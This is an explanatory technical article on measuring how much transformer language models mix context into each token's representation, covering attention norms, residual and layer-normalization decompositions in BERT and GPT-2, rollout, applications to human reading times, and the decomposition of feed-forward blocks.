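# Measuring how much autoregressive language models mix context, with residual connections and layer normalization included

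## What context-mixing measures are and what they showed in BERT

A context-mixing measure estimates how much of a language model's internal representation of a word comes from the other words in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that build each word's representation by repeatedly combining it with information from other positions. To find out where that combining happens and how strong it is, researchers for some years relied mostly on attention weights, numbers that the network already computes and that are easy to plot. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups showed, mainly on Google's BERT, that attention weights greatly overstate the mixing because they leave out the lengths of the vectors involved and two other parts of each layer, the residual connection and layer normalization.

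### The parts of a transformer layer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the standard version). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the attention step in each layer as essentially a weighted sum. To update the token at position *i*, an attention head compares it with every token *j* it can access and gives each one an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head also multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to get a value vector, which carries what that token will pass on. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix brings the result back to full width. Each layer has several heads working in parallel (12 in BERT-base).

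The layer adds the attention output to the old vector, and this addition is the residual connection. Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as a residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every component adds its output. Layer normalization keeps the vector's values in a steady range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned offset. Multi-head attention, its residual connection and layer normalization together form the attention block. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time and so moves no information between tokens.

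Models apply normalization at different points. BERT is post-norm, which means it normalizes after the residual addition. GPT-2 and Llama are pre-norm, which means they normalize the input to attention but not the residual stream itself.

They also differ in what each position can attend to. BERT is an encoder, so each position can attend to the whole text. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which use a causal mask to restrict each position to itself and earlier positions. This lets the model learn to predict the next token without having the answer in its input. To predict, a model multiplies the last layer's vector by another matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

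An encoder needs a different training task. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens and usually replaces them with a special token, [MASK], and the model has to recover the originals. BERT and its relatives are therefore called "masked language models", a name unrelated to the causal mask. BERT's input also contains a [CLS] token at the start and a [SEP] token after each segment of text, and both matter a good deal when interpreting attention weights.

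### Why an attention weight is a poor measure of contribution

What attention adds to a token's vector is a sum of weighted vectors, and the size of each term depends on the vector as well as on the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head as

$$\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices and $b_V$ is a learned offset. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose $f(x)$ has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on another whose $f(x)$ has length 5. The heavily weighted token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other a vector of length 0.5. A plot of the weights would suggest the opposite ranking. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed to measure the length (the norm) of $\alpha f(x)$.

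Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that [SEP] tokens in BERT receive very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues reran the analysis on the same 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the vectors these large weights multiply were short. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between the weight on a [SEP] token and the length of its $f(x)$ was −0.69. It was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and close to zero for all other tokens. A head can thus place most of its weight on [SEP] and add very little to the token it is updating, which fits Clark and colleagues' guess that such attention works as a "no-op". Word frequency also matters. The rarer a word is, the longer its $f(x)$ tends to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights show almost no relation to frequency.

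### Splitting the attention block token by token

Norms correct the account of attention, but they still say nothing about the vector that the residual connection carries past it. The same team took that up in Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. Their aim was to write the output of the whole block as a sum with one vector for each input token. For a post-norm model the block computes

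$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i, X) + x_i\big),$$

where $X$ is the whole set of input vectors. Attention is already a sum over tokens, as above, once the heads are added together. The residual term $x_i$ plainly belongs to token *i*. Layer normalization is the awkward part, since dividing by a standard deviation is not a linear operation. But the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, and for any given input the standard deviation is just a number. Write $y$ for the vector that enters the normalization, $y_j$ for token *j*'s part of it, $m$ for the mean and $s(y)$ for the standard deviation of the whole. Then each part can go through the normalization separately:

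$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma,$$

with $\gamma$ the learned weights and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. Adding up these pieces, plus the learned offset, gives back exactly what the layer computed. The offset belongs to no token and drops out of the analysis.

Each piece is a transformed vector, the part of the block's output that comes from one input token. The pieces then fall into two groups. The context part, $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}$, is the sum of the transformed vectors from all tokens other than *i*. The token's own part, $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}$, contains the residual vector plus whatever attention the token pays to itself. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

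$$r_i = \frac{\|\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\| + \|\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}\|}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the context and the token itself contribute vectors of equal length. The formula sums the context vectors before taking the length, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel and add little to the ratio.

The split breaks the output down exactly, but it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, although they depend on every token in the text. Deleting a token and running the model again would change all of them. The ratio therefore describes how one particular output is made up, and it may not match what would happen to that output without the context.

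### The ratios in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for 32 masked language models: BERT in five sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base that differ only in the random seed used in training, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT trained without one of BERT's tasks. The main results come from the Wikipedia passages, with some tokens masked as in training. For comparison, they also computed four versions of the ratio that each leave something out.

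| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, lowest to highest | RoBERTa-base, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 45.0–100.0% | 95.8% |
| Attention, with vector norms | 85.2% | 4.9–100.0% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual | 48.6% | 22.5–50.0% | 47.9% |
| Vector norms, with the real residual | 22.3% | 2.0–65.7% | 19.6% |
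| Vector norms, real residual and layer normalization | 18.8% | 1.3–61.3% | 16.2% |

Most of the fall comes from the residual connection. With norms alone, the context seems to supply 85% of the output in BERT-base, but adding the real residual vector to the sum lowers this to 22%. At the final figure of 18.8%, the token's own part is a little over four times as long as everything the context adds. The fixed-half row is hardly a measurement, since it is the first row divided by two and therefore can never exceed 50%.

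The ratio varies little across seeds and datasets. The 25 seeds average 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and BERT-base gives between 18.3% and 18.6% on three other datasets (film reviews, sentence pairs for inference, and news). The ratio varies more with model size, from 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny to 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large. Layer normalization lowers the ratio in BERT-base but barely changes it in RoBERTa-large, where the mean goes from 19.8% to 19.7%.

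The residual connection simply adds two vectors, and Kobayashi and colleagues say the ratio is far below one half because the attention output is short. They estimated how much the value and output matrices stretch or shrink a typical vector, under the rough assumptions that all heads share the same weights and that inputs look like random noise. The factor was 0.88 for BERT-base, 0.80 for BERT-large and 1.86 for BERT-tiny, which is consistent with BERT-tiny's higher ratio. Attention also tends to give large weights to short vectors, which shrinks the output further. This explanation looks incomplete, though, because RoBERTa-base has one of the lowest ratios of the set despite an estimated factor of 1.30.

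The low ratio helps explain why several groups had been able to remove many of BERT's learned attention patterns, or replace them with uniform ones, with almost no loss in performance. If the residual connection outweighs most of what attention produces, changing the attention patterns should have less effect on the output.

Ratios also fall with depth. The rank correlation between layer number and mean ratio is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base, so the early layers mix in relatively more context. In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, [MASK] tokens have higher ratios than tokens overall (19–30% against 15–20%), and the other models show a similar gap. This fits the training task, because the model mostly has to reproduce an ordinary token as it stands but can find a masked word only from context. BERT-base also mixes more context into common words than into rare ones, but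 this pattern is less dependable. It is stronger in BERT-large, vanishes in BERT-medium and reverses in the smaller versions.

### From one layer to the whole model

Each layer works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so a ratio of about 19% per layer does not mean that the final representations contain only 19% context. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout, the standard way to combine the mixing across layers. For each layer, rollout takes a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of position *i*'s new vector that comes from position *j*. To find how much an input token contributes to a later representation, it multiplies the shares along each path between them through the layers and adds up the products. Multiplying the matrices, from the last layer down to the first, does this for all tokens at once.

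Abnar and Zuidema built their matrices from attention weights. They reasoned that attention with a residual connection computes $V + W_{att}V = (W_{att} + I)V$, where $W_{att}$ holds the weights averaged over heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for each token's own vector. Rescaling so that every row adds up to 1 gives

$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I.$$

In a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout tracked the effect of each input word much better than raw attention did. A word's effect was how far the probability of the right answer moved when that word was blanked out. Final-layer attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. On a pretrained model fine-tuned for sentiment, the comparison was with gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input), and the correlations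 were only 0.09 for attention and 0.13 for rollout.

The two halves in the formula assume that both terms are equal in size, which the 2021 measurements contradict. The error compounds over layers. Over 12 layers, the path that stays at one position throughout retains about 0.02% of the original token if each layer keeps half, but about 7% if each layer keeps 80%. A fixed half also doesn't account for variation in the ratio between tokens and layers, from about 1% to over 60% in BERT-base.

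In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of replacing the fixed half with measured ratios. They fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks, used rollout to score each input token's contribution to the final [CLS] vector, and compared the scores with gradient-based importance. With attention weights and the fixed half, the rank correlations were −0.24 on film reviews, −0.05 on inference and 0.13 on hate speech. Using measured ratios instead of the fixed half raised them to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.53. With vector norms in place of attention weights, the same change raised the correlations from 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48 to 0.73, 0.75 and 0.66.

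When Modarressi and colleagues added only the attention block's normalization, which is the 2021 method, the correlation on film reviews fell to −0.21. It recovered to 0.77 when they also added the second normalization, at the end of the layer. They noticed that the two normalizations have extreme learned weights in the same few dimensions but in opposite directions, and they suspect that the effects partly cancel. Their full method, GlobEnc, includes both normalizations but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network between them.

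Gradients only approximate what a model uses, so agreement with them does not prove a measure correct. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) applied a different test and also questioned the use of norms. A norm ignores direction, so a long transformed vector scores highly even if it points away from the block's output, and a few outsized dimensions can dominate the score. The paper's alternative, ALTI, scores a token by how close its transformed vector lies to the output. The test deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of BERT's predicted class fell. On film reviews the average fall was 0.074 for fixed-residual rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.317 for ALTI. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made a negligible difference, which suggests that the collapse Modarressi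 and colleagues saw is due more to measuring with norms than to the split itself. The large gap between context and token in BERT probably does not depend on the use of norms, but the exact figure of 18.8% does.

All of these experiments used encoders. Abnar and Zuidema warned that under a causal mask, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, which would bias rollout toward the early tokens unless it is first corrected for how many tokens each position can attend to. There is also reason to doubt that BERT's ratios would carry over to decoders, because a decoder has to predict a new token at every position, which makes each position more like [MASK] than like an ordinary word in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues considered their method applicable to other kinds of transformer and left different arrangements of normalization for later work, but they noted that "our experiments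 were limited to the Transformer-based masked language models".

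## Adapting the measure to GPT-2's masked, pre-norm layers

The algebra that splits BERT's attention block token by token needs only small changes for GPT-2, but the resulting ratio has a different meaning. GPT-2 normalizes each token's vector before attention and adds attention's output to an unnormalized residual stream. Its causal mask also gives each position a different amount of context. Both features shift the mixing ratio regardless of what the model has learned about language, so any comparison with BERT's 19% needs to account for them.

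### The split for a pre-norm layer

Each GPT-2 layer has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. If $x_i$ is the stream at position *i* when it enters the layer, $\tilde{x}_i$ the stream after attention and $x'_i$ the stream when it leaves, then

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big), \qquad x'_i = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{FF}\big(\mathrm{LN}'(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

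The aim is to write $\tilde{x}_i$ as a sum with one vector for each token. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, worked out the attention term, starting with the normalization of each input:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x_j) = \frac{x_j - m(x_j)}{s(x_j)} \odot \gamma + \beta = x_j L_j + \beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the learned offset. If we treat the standard deviation as a constant, as the BERT analysis does, the mean subtraction, the division and the learned weights combine into a single matrix $L_j$. Each token has its own standard deviation, so each has its own matrix.

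Attention comes next and works as it does in BERT. Adding up the heads gives token *j*'s transformed vector:

$$T_i(x_j) = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\big(x_j L_j W^h_V W^h_O + \theta^h\big), \qquad \theta^h = (\beta W^h_V + b^h_V)\,W^h_O,$$

where the superscript *h* marks a head and $\theta^h$ collects its offsets. The last step adds the raw residual vector $x_i$ to the token's own part:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j<i} T_i(x_j)}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{x_i + T_i(x_i)}_{\text{own token}} + b_O.$$

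The analysis omits the output offset $b_O$ because it doesn't come from any token. The mixing ratio then compares the lengths of the two parts, as in BERT. Ferrando and colleagues' $T$ covers only attention, because they count the residual separately when they trace a prediction, so using $T$ for a mixing ratio requires adding $x_i$ back.

Like the BERT version, this derivation freezes the attention weights and the standard deviations at their values from a particular run. This leaves only fixed multiplications and additions, so the terms sum exactly to the layer's output in that run. Ablation experiments are needed to check whether freezing these values gives misleading results. The same steps work for Llama, where RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction and groups of heads share value matrices.

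More than one exact sum is possible, however. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its offset terms add up to the same vector $\theta^h$ whichever tokens it attends to. Ferrando and colleagues divide this vector among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, much as Kobayashi and colleagues did with the value offset in BERT. Setting $\theta^h$ aside along with $b_O$ would also give an exact sum, but the ratio would be somewhat different.

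### Why a growing residual lowers the ratio

In BERT, normalization follows the residual addition, so it divides the context part and the token's own part by the same standard deviation, which cancels out of the ratio. Only the mean subtraction and the learned weights can change the ratio, and in BERT-base they changed it only modestly. In GPT-2, the standard deviations divide only what passes through attention. The residual vector bypasses normalization, so its length is unchanged.

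If every vector entering a GPT-2 layer became ten times longer without changing direction, the normalized inputs would stay the same, so attention would compute the same weights and the same update. The layer would add that same update to a residual vector ten times as long, so the ratio would fall sharply. This can hardly happen in BERT, where every vector entering an attention block has just passed through a normalization that sets its length.

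For an example with numbers, take a token whose residual vector has length 10. Its attention to itself adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, which makes its own part 11 long, and the context adds a vector of length 3. The mixing ratio is

$$\frac{3}{3+11} = 21\%.$$

Some layers later, the residual vector has grown to 40 and the attention update is exactly the same. The token's own part is now 41 long, and the ratio is

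$$\frac{3}{3+41} = 7\%.$$

Some growth is expected, because every sublayer adds to the stream and nothing shrinks it back. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if the updates are independent random vectors of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum equals the number of updates, so the stream's length grows as the square root of that number. By the last attention sublayer of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the stream is the sum of the initial embedding and 22 updates. If all of these had length 1, the stream would be about $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$ long. A further update of length 1, even one made up entirely of context, would have a ratio of only $1/(1+4.8)$, or 17%. The first attention update, which is added to the embedding alone, would have a ratio of 50%.

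Trained models need not follow this pattern, since later layers can learn to write longer vectors. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training, discourages this. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and divided the length of each attention output by the length of the stream it was added to. This quotient held fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle and seemed to rise again in the last few layers. The stream grew rapidly, while the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. The measure is close to a mixing ratio but not identical, because an attention output also includes what a token draws from itself.

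*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, an almost fivefold increase. Attention outputs grow at about the same rate until roughly layer 30, then fall behind. The ratio need not fall while both grow at the same rate, so the effect in the worked example should appear in GPT-2 XL mainly after layer 30. GPT-2 small's stream grows faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models the stream shrinks over part of the depth.

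Heimersheim and Turner favor the explanation that the residual stream grows because the model drowns out old features instead of deleting them. A sublayer receives only the normalized stream, so it cannot easily compute the exact vector that would cancel an old feature, but it can drown that feature out by writing new ones that are a few percent longer. As support, they found that the combined value and output matrices of GPT-2 XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. However, they call their reason for the growth a guess, and when they fed random vectors through those matrices, the outputs were about five times too long.

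The fall in the ratio is more than an artifact. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that in a pre-norm model the next computation depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its length, so an update matters to the next sublayer through how far it turns the stream. If the context vector in the worked example is perpendicular to the token's own part, it turns the stream by about 15 degrees when that part is 11 long, but by only 4 degrees when it is 41 long. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument about training. As the stream lengthens, later layers need ever larger updates to change it meaningfully, and weight decay works against these larger updates.

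A low ratio late in a pre-norm model means that the context changes the residual stream little at that point. It doesn't mean that attention has brought in less information than before, since a later layer can still pick out a small component if its weights are sensitive to that direction. A study that reports only ratios cannot distinguish a shorter attention output from a longer residual.

### Cancellation between context vectors

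The mixing ratio adds up the context vectors before measuring their length. Suppose that the context part of length 3 in the example comes from two earlier tokens, with transformed vectors $(4, 0)$ and $(-4, 3)$. Their lengths are 4 and 5, but their sum is $(0, 3)$, which has length 3. With a token's own part of length 11, the two ways of measuring give

$$\frac{\|v_1+v_2\|}{\|v_1+v_2\|+11} = \frac{3}{14} = 21\%, \qquad \frac{\|v_1\|+\|v_2\|}{\|v_1\|+\|v_2\|+11} = \frac{9}{20} = 45\%.$$

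Kobayashi and colleagues' version uses the length of the summed vectors, which is never greater than the sum of their lengths and equals it if all the vectors point the same way. It describes what reaches the stream. The sum of lengths describes how much each token sends, including what the others cancel, and is the natural choice for ranking individual tokens. A mixing figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it uses.

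Neither version accounts for the angle between the context part and the token's own part. If the context part has length 3 and the own part has length 11, the ratio is 21% whatever the angle. When the two point in opposite directions, the context erases some of what was there and the output has length 8. When they are perpendicular, the context adds something new and the output has length about 11.4. Csordás and colleagues measured the angle between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The first layer's output was nearly perpendicular to the stream, as one would expect if it mainly brings in information from neighboring tokens. The next few layers mostly reinforced what was there, the rest of the first half tended to erase it, and the second half tended to reinforce it. They caution that when an update erases one feature and writes another, the angle may not reveal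 the new one.

### What the causal mask does to the ratio

The first token in a decoder has no context, so its attention weight on itself is always 1, its context part is an empty sum, and its mixing ratio is zero in every layer. This zero lowers the average ratio by a hundredth of its value in a text of 100 tokens and by a fifth in a text of five. Some users of GPT-2 put its end-of-text token at the start of the input. The first token of the text can then attend to the end-of-text token, and whatever it takes from there counts as context, even though the end-of-text token carries no information about the text.

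In GPT-2, later positions can attend to more tokens than earlier ones. The Wikipedia passages on which Kobayashi and colleagues tested BERT average 122 tokens. In a passage of that length, each position in an encoder can attend to 121 others, while a position in a decoder can attend to an average of 60.5 earlier ones. An average over all positions in GPT-2 therefore combines positions that have little or no context with positions that have a lot, so two averages are comparable only if the texts are of similar length.

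The mask makes the ratio zero at the first position, but how it changes after that depends on the model and the text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the available tokens, the context receives half the attention weight at position 2, 90% at position 10 and 99% at position 100. The context part of the output can still get shorter, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Suppose all the value vectors have length 1 after the output matrix. If they point in unrelated directions, the context part is about 0.5 long at position 2, 0.3 at position 10 and 0.1 at position 100. If they all point in the same direction, its length rises from 0.5 toward 1. Real value vectors lie somewhere in between, and heads rarely spread their attention evenly.

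### Where the attention block ends

BERT and GPT-2 both apply a normalization right after the attention update. In BERT the normalized vector becomes the new stream, whereas in GPT-2 it goes only into the feed-forward network and the stream continues unchanged. GPT-2's normalization therefore belongs to the feed-forward sublayer, so the derivation above leaves it out.

Including the layer normalization before the feed-forward network is also valid, but it measures how much of that network's input comes from context. The difference may be small, because the division by the standard deviation cancels out of the ratio, as it does in BERT. The learned weights can still matter if they strongly favor a few coordinates in which one of the two contributions, from context or from the token itself, is large.

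### An early application to reading times

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, applied the norm-based analysis to GPT-2, including the normalization before the feed-forward network, to predict how long people take to read each word. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, so the standard predictor is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding text. Surprisal does not cover everything that slows readers down. In cue-based retrieval, a theory of sentence memory, a word such as a verb prompts the reader to retrieve earlier words that match certain cues, and retrieval becomes harder when several candidates match. Ryu and Lewis (2021) had proposed that attention works similarly and that widely spread attention corresponds to interference between candidates. Their evidence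 came from one specialized head, and a version that combined heads predicted ordinary reading times poorly once surprisal was included.

Oh and Schuler compared three ways to assign a share to each token that a head can attend to. The first uses the raw attention weights. The norm-based variant multiplies each weight by the length of the token's vector after the value and output matrices, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The full variant also includes the residual connection and the normalization that follows it. Because a layer's heads share one residual connection, Oh and Schuler divided it equally, adding a twelfth of the residual vector to the current token's part in each of GPT-2 small's 12 heads. The shares come from individual vector lengths within each head, so they ignore cancellation between tokens and between heads, and one minus the current token's share is therefore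 not the mixing ratio.

From these shares they built four predictors:

- **Normalized attention entropy** measures how widely a head spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It drops the current token, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, computes their entropy and divides by the highest entropy possible for that number of tokens. Four earlier tokens with equal shares score 1. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.68.
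- **Change in entropy** is the absolute difference between this score and the score at the previous token.
- **Manhattan distance** adds up how much every token's share has changed since the previous position.
- **Earth mover's distance** also takes into account how far along the text the shares have moved.

The residual vector is counted toward the current token, which entropy leaves out. The full variant can therefore affect entropy only through the normalization, and the residual itself enters only the Manhattan and earth mover's distances. The residual also makes the Manhattan distance harder to interpret. Suppose the current token's share is *p* at two consecutive positions and the shares of all the older tokens stay the same. The previous token loses *p* and the new one gains *p*, so the distance is 2*p*, although the head has not changed how it treats the older text. Oh and Schuler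 interpret a large distance as a shift of attention, but part of the distance reflects how strongly each token's own vector dominates, which is close to the opposite of context mixing.

They computed the predictors for only the top layer of GPT-2 small, reasoning that its attention feeds most directly into the prediction, and summed them over heads. The reading times came from two English datasets. In the Natural Stories corpus, 181 people read ten stories totaling 10,245 words at their own pace, one word at a time. The Dundee corpus has eye-tracking records of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials totaling 51,501 words. For Dundee, they used go-past duration, the time from first looking at a word until the eyes move past it. After filtering, 770,102 observations remained for Natural Stories and 195,507 for Dundee. They used half of each set to fit the regressions, a quarter to choose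 among predictors and a quarter for the final test. Every regression already included word length, word position, word frequency and GPT-2 small's surprisal, and the Dundee regressions also included details of eye movement.

On the data used to choose predictors, most of them improved the fit, and including vector norms generally helped. The best entropy predictor used the norm-based shares without the residual, and the best distance predictor was the Manhattan distance with the full variant. Oh and Schuler used these two in the final test. The results below give each effect as the predicted increase in reading time when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

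| Dataset | Predictor | Effect | Effect of surprisal in the same regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Entropy, norm-based | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Natural Stories | Manhattan distance, full variant | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Dundee | Entropy, norm-based | not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee | Manhattan distance, full variant | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

The gain over surprisal is considerable for self-paced reading and small for eye tracking. The case for the full variant is weaker than the table suggests. On Natural Stories, adding entropy to a regression with the Manhattan distance significantly improved the prediction, but adding the distance to a regression with entropy did not (*p* = 0.236). Only the distance takes the residual into account, so including the residual gave no detectable improvement over the entropy predictor. The two predictors also have a correlation of about 0.9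 in both datasets. For most predictors, the three variants correlate with one another at above 0.85. The final tests compared each chosen predictor with a regression that had no attention predictor, so they did not test the full variant against the norm-based one. Dundee provides better evidence for the full variant, whose Manhattan distance was the only attention predictor to pass the final test there.

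Oh and Schuler also found that the Manhattan distance was higher for nouns at the end of a subject phrase than for other nouns, at 19.0 against 16.5 in Natural Stories and 19.0 against 16.7 in Dundee. They connect this with the effort of moving from subject to predicate. Tokenization could also contribute. When GPT-2 splits a word into several tokens, Oh and Schuler add up the tokens' values, so split words tend to score higher. Their regressions control for word length and frequency, but their comparison of nouns does not.

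Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) later found a smaller entropy effect in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on newspaper text and applied the norm-based entropy to Natural Stories. The effect was 1.77 ms per standard deviation, about a quarter of the original figure, against an average reading time of 335 ms. Their regression also controlled for the frequency of two- and three-word sequences, so their figure is not strictly comparable with the original. A model that attends to whole phrases as well as words gave a larger effect of 2.91 ms, and each model explained some variation that the other did not.

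### What a fit to human reading can establish

A predictor that improves on surprisal must contain information about the text that surprisal and the other controls lack, so GPT-2's attention patterns are related to something that affects readers. This relation tends to become clearer when vector norms are included. This does not show that the shares correctly describe how GPT-2 uses context. The experiment does not change the model or check what its output depends on, and data from human readers cannot be used to verify the model's internal computation.

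A measure that fits reading times better can describe the model less accurately. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from larger models tends to underpredict reading times. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest that reading times mostly follow simple statistics about single words and pairs of words. They tested Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, on eye-tracking data from 470 people. In almost all cases, a model's surprisal fit reading times best at the point in training when it was closest to these statistics. They also cite earlier studies in which limiting a model's context, or biasing it toward recent words, improved the fit. If readers rely mainly on the last word or two, a measure that underestimates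 a model's use of distant context could fit their reading times better than an accurate one.

The choice of layer and the summing of heads are also questionable. According to *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), representations from the early layers of GPT-2 and a related multilingual model predict the first moments of looking at a word better than surprisal does in a study of five languages, while surprisal better predicts total reading time. The top layer therefore may not be the best one for finding links with human reading. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, object to the memory analogy itself. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which would amount to 144 retrievals per word, whereas retrieval theories allow one or two. It is also unclear how to combine heads into a single measure of difficulty, because one head might find a verb's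 subject by its grammatical number and another by its meaning, and each would then show a different kind of interference. To avoid this problem, Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network with a single attention head, and its attention reproduced both kinds of interference seen in a human experiment.

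## How GPT-2 and OPT compare with BERT when the whole layer is counted

BERT's mixing ratio of about 19% describes only the attention block. About two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters are in the feed-forward network that follows, which cannot bring in information from other positions but can strengthen or weaken what attention has already brought in. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) extended the token-by-token split to the whole layer and applied it to eleven masked models and two causal ones, GPT-2 and Meta's OPT. On average, the feed-forward networks and normalizations in BERT and GPT-2 rearrange token contributions by roughly similar amounts, but the most influential feed-forward networks are at different depths.

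### How a feed-forward network changes the balance between tokens

The vector that enters the feed-forward network at position *i* is already a sum of parts, one from each token. The network computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = g(zW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ widens the vector (by a factor of four in GPT-2), the activation function $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ returns the vector to its original width. The coordinates of the widened vector are the network's neurons. BERT and GPT-2 use the GELU activation, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. If a token contributes mainly to neurons whose total before the activation is strongly negative, most of its contribution disappears. The matrices also change the balance between tokens, because they stretch some directions more than others.

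Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the products, but this doesn't hold for the activation function. For example, GELU(3 − 3) is 0, while GELU(3) + GELU(−3) is 2.99. If the activation were applied to each token's part separately, the results would not add up to what the network computed, so earlier norm-based analyses left out the feed-forward network.

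Kobayashi and colleagues restored the split with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method starts at a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way. Take one neuron, let $x_j$ be token *j*'s part of its input, and let $s$ be the sum of all the parts. With a baseline of zero, token *j*'s share of the neuron's output is

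$$x_j \int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}.$$

The shares add up to $g(s)$ exactly, because $g(0) = 0$. If the activation were not zero at the baseline, there would be a remainder that belongs to no token. The learned offsets also receive a share, which the analysis leaves out, as it does elsewhere.

This formula multiplies every token's part in a given neuron by the same factor, $g(s)/s$. For GELU the factor lies between 0 and 1. It is about 0.5 when $s$ is close to zero, 0.999 when $s$ is 3 and 0.001 when $s$ is −3. The balance between tokens changes because the factor differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose that token A adds $(1, -4)$ to two neurons and token B adds $(2, 1)$. Before the activation, A's part has length 4.1 and B's has length 2.2. The totals are 3 and −3, so the first neuron keeps nearly all of each token's part and the second keeps almost none. After the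 activation, A's part has length 1.0 and B's has length 2.0, so B now contributes more than A.

As with the attention weights, the split is exact for a particular run but treats each neuron's factor as a constant. Other ways of dividing the output also add up correctly. The best-known alternative is Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every possible subset of the other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues compared Shapley values with integrated gradients on BERT-tiny, using ten short inputs, and got similar results. For a text of 15 tokens, the Shapley calculations took more than 15 minutes, whereas integrated gradients took less than a second. Even so, they expected their method to need a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The formula is also longer for Llama's feed-forward networks, because they multiply two different projections of the input.

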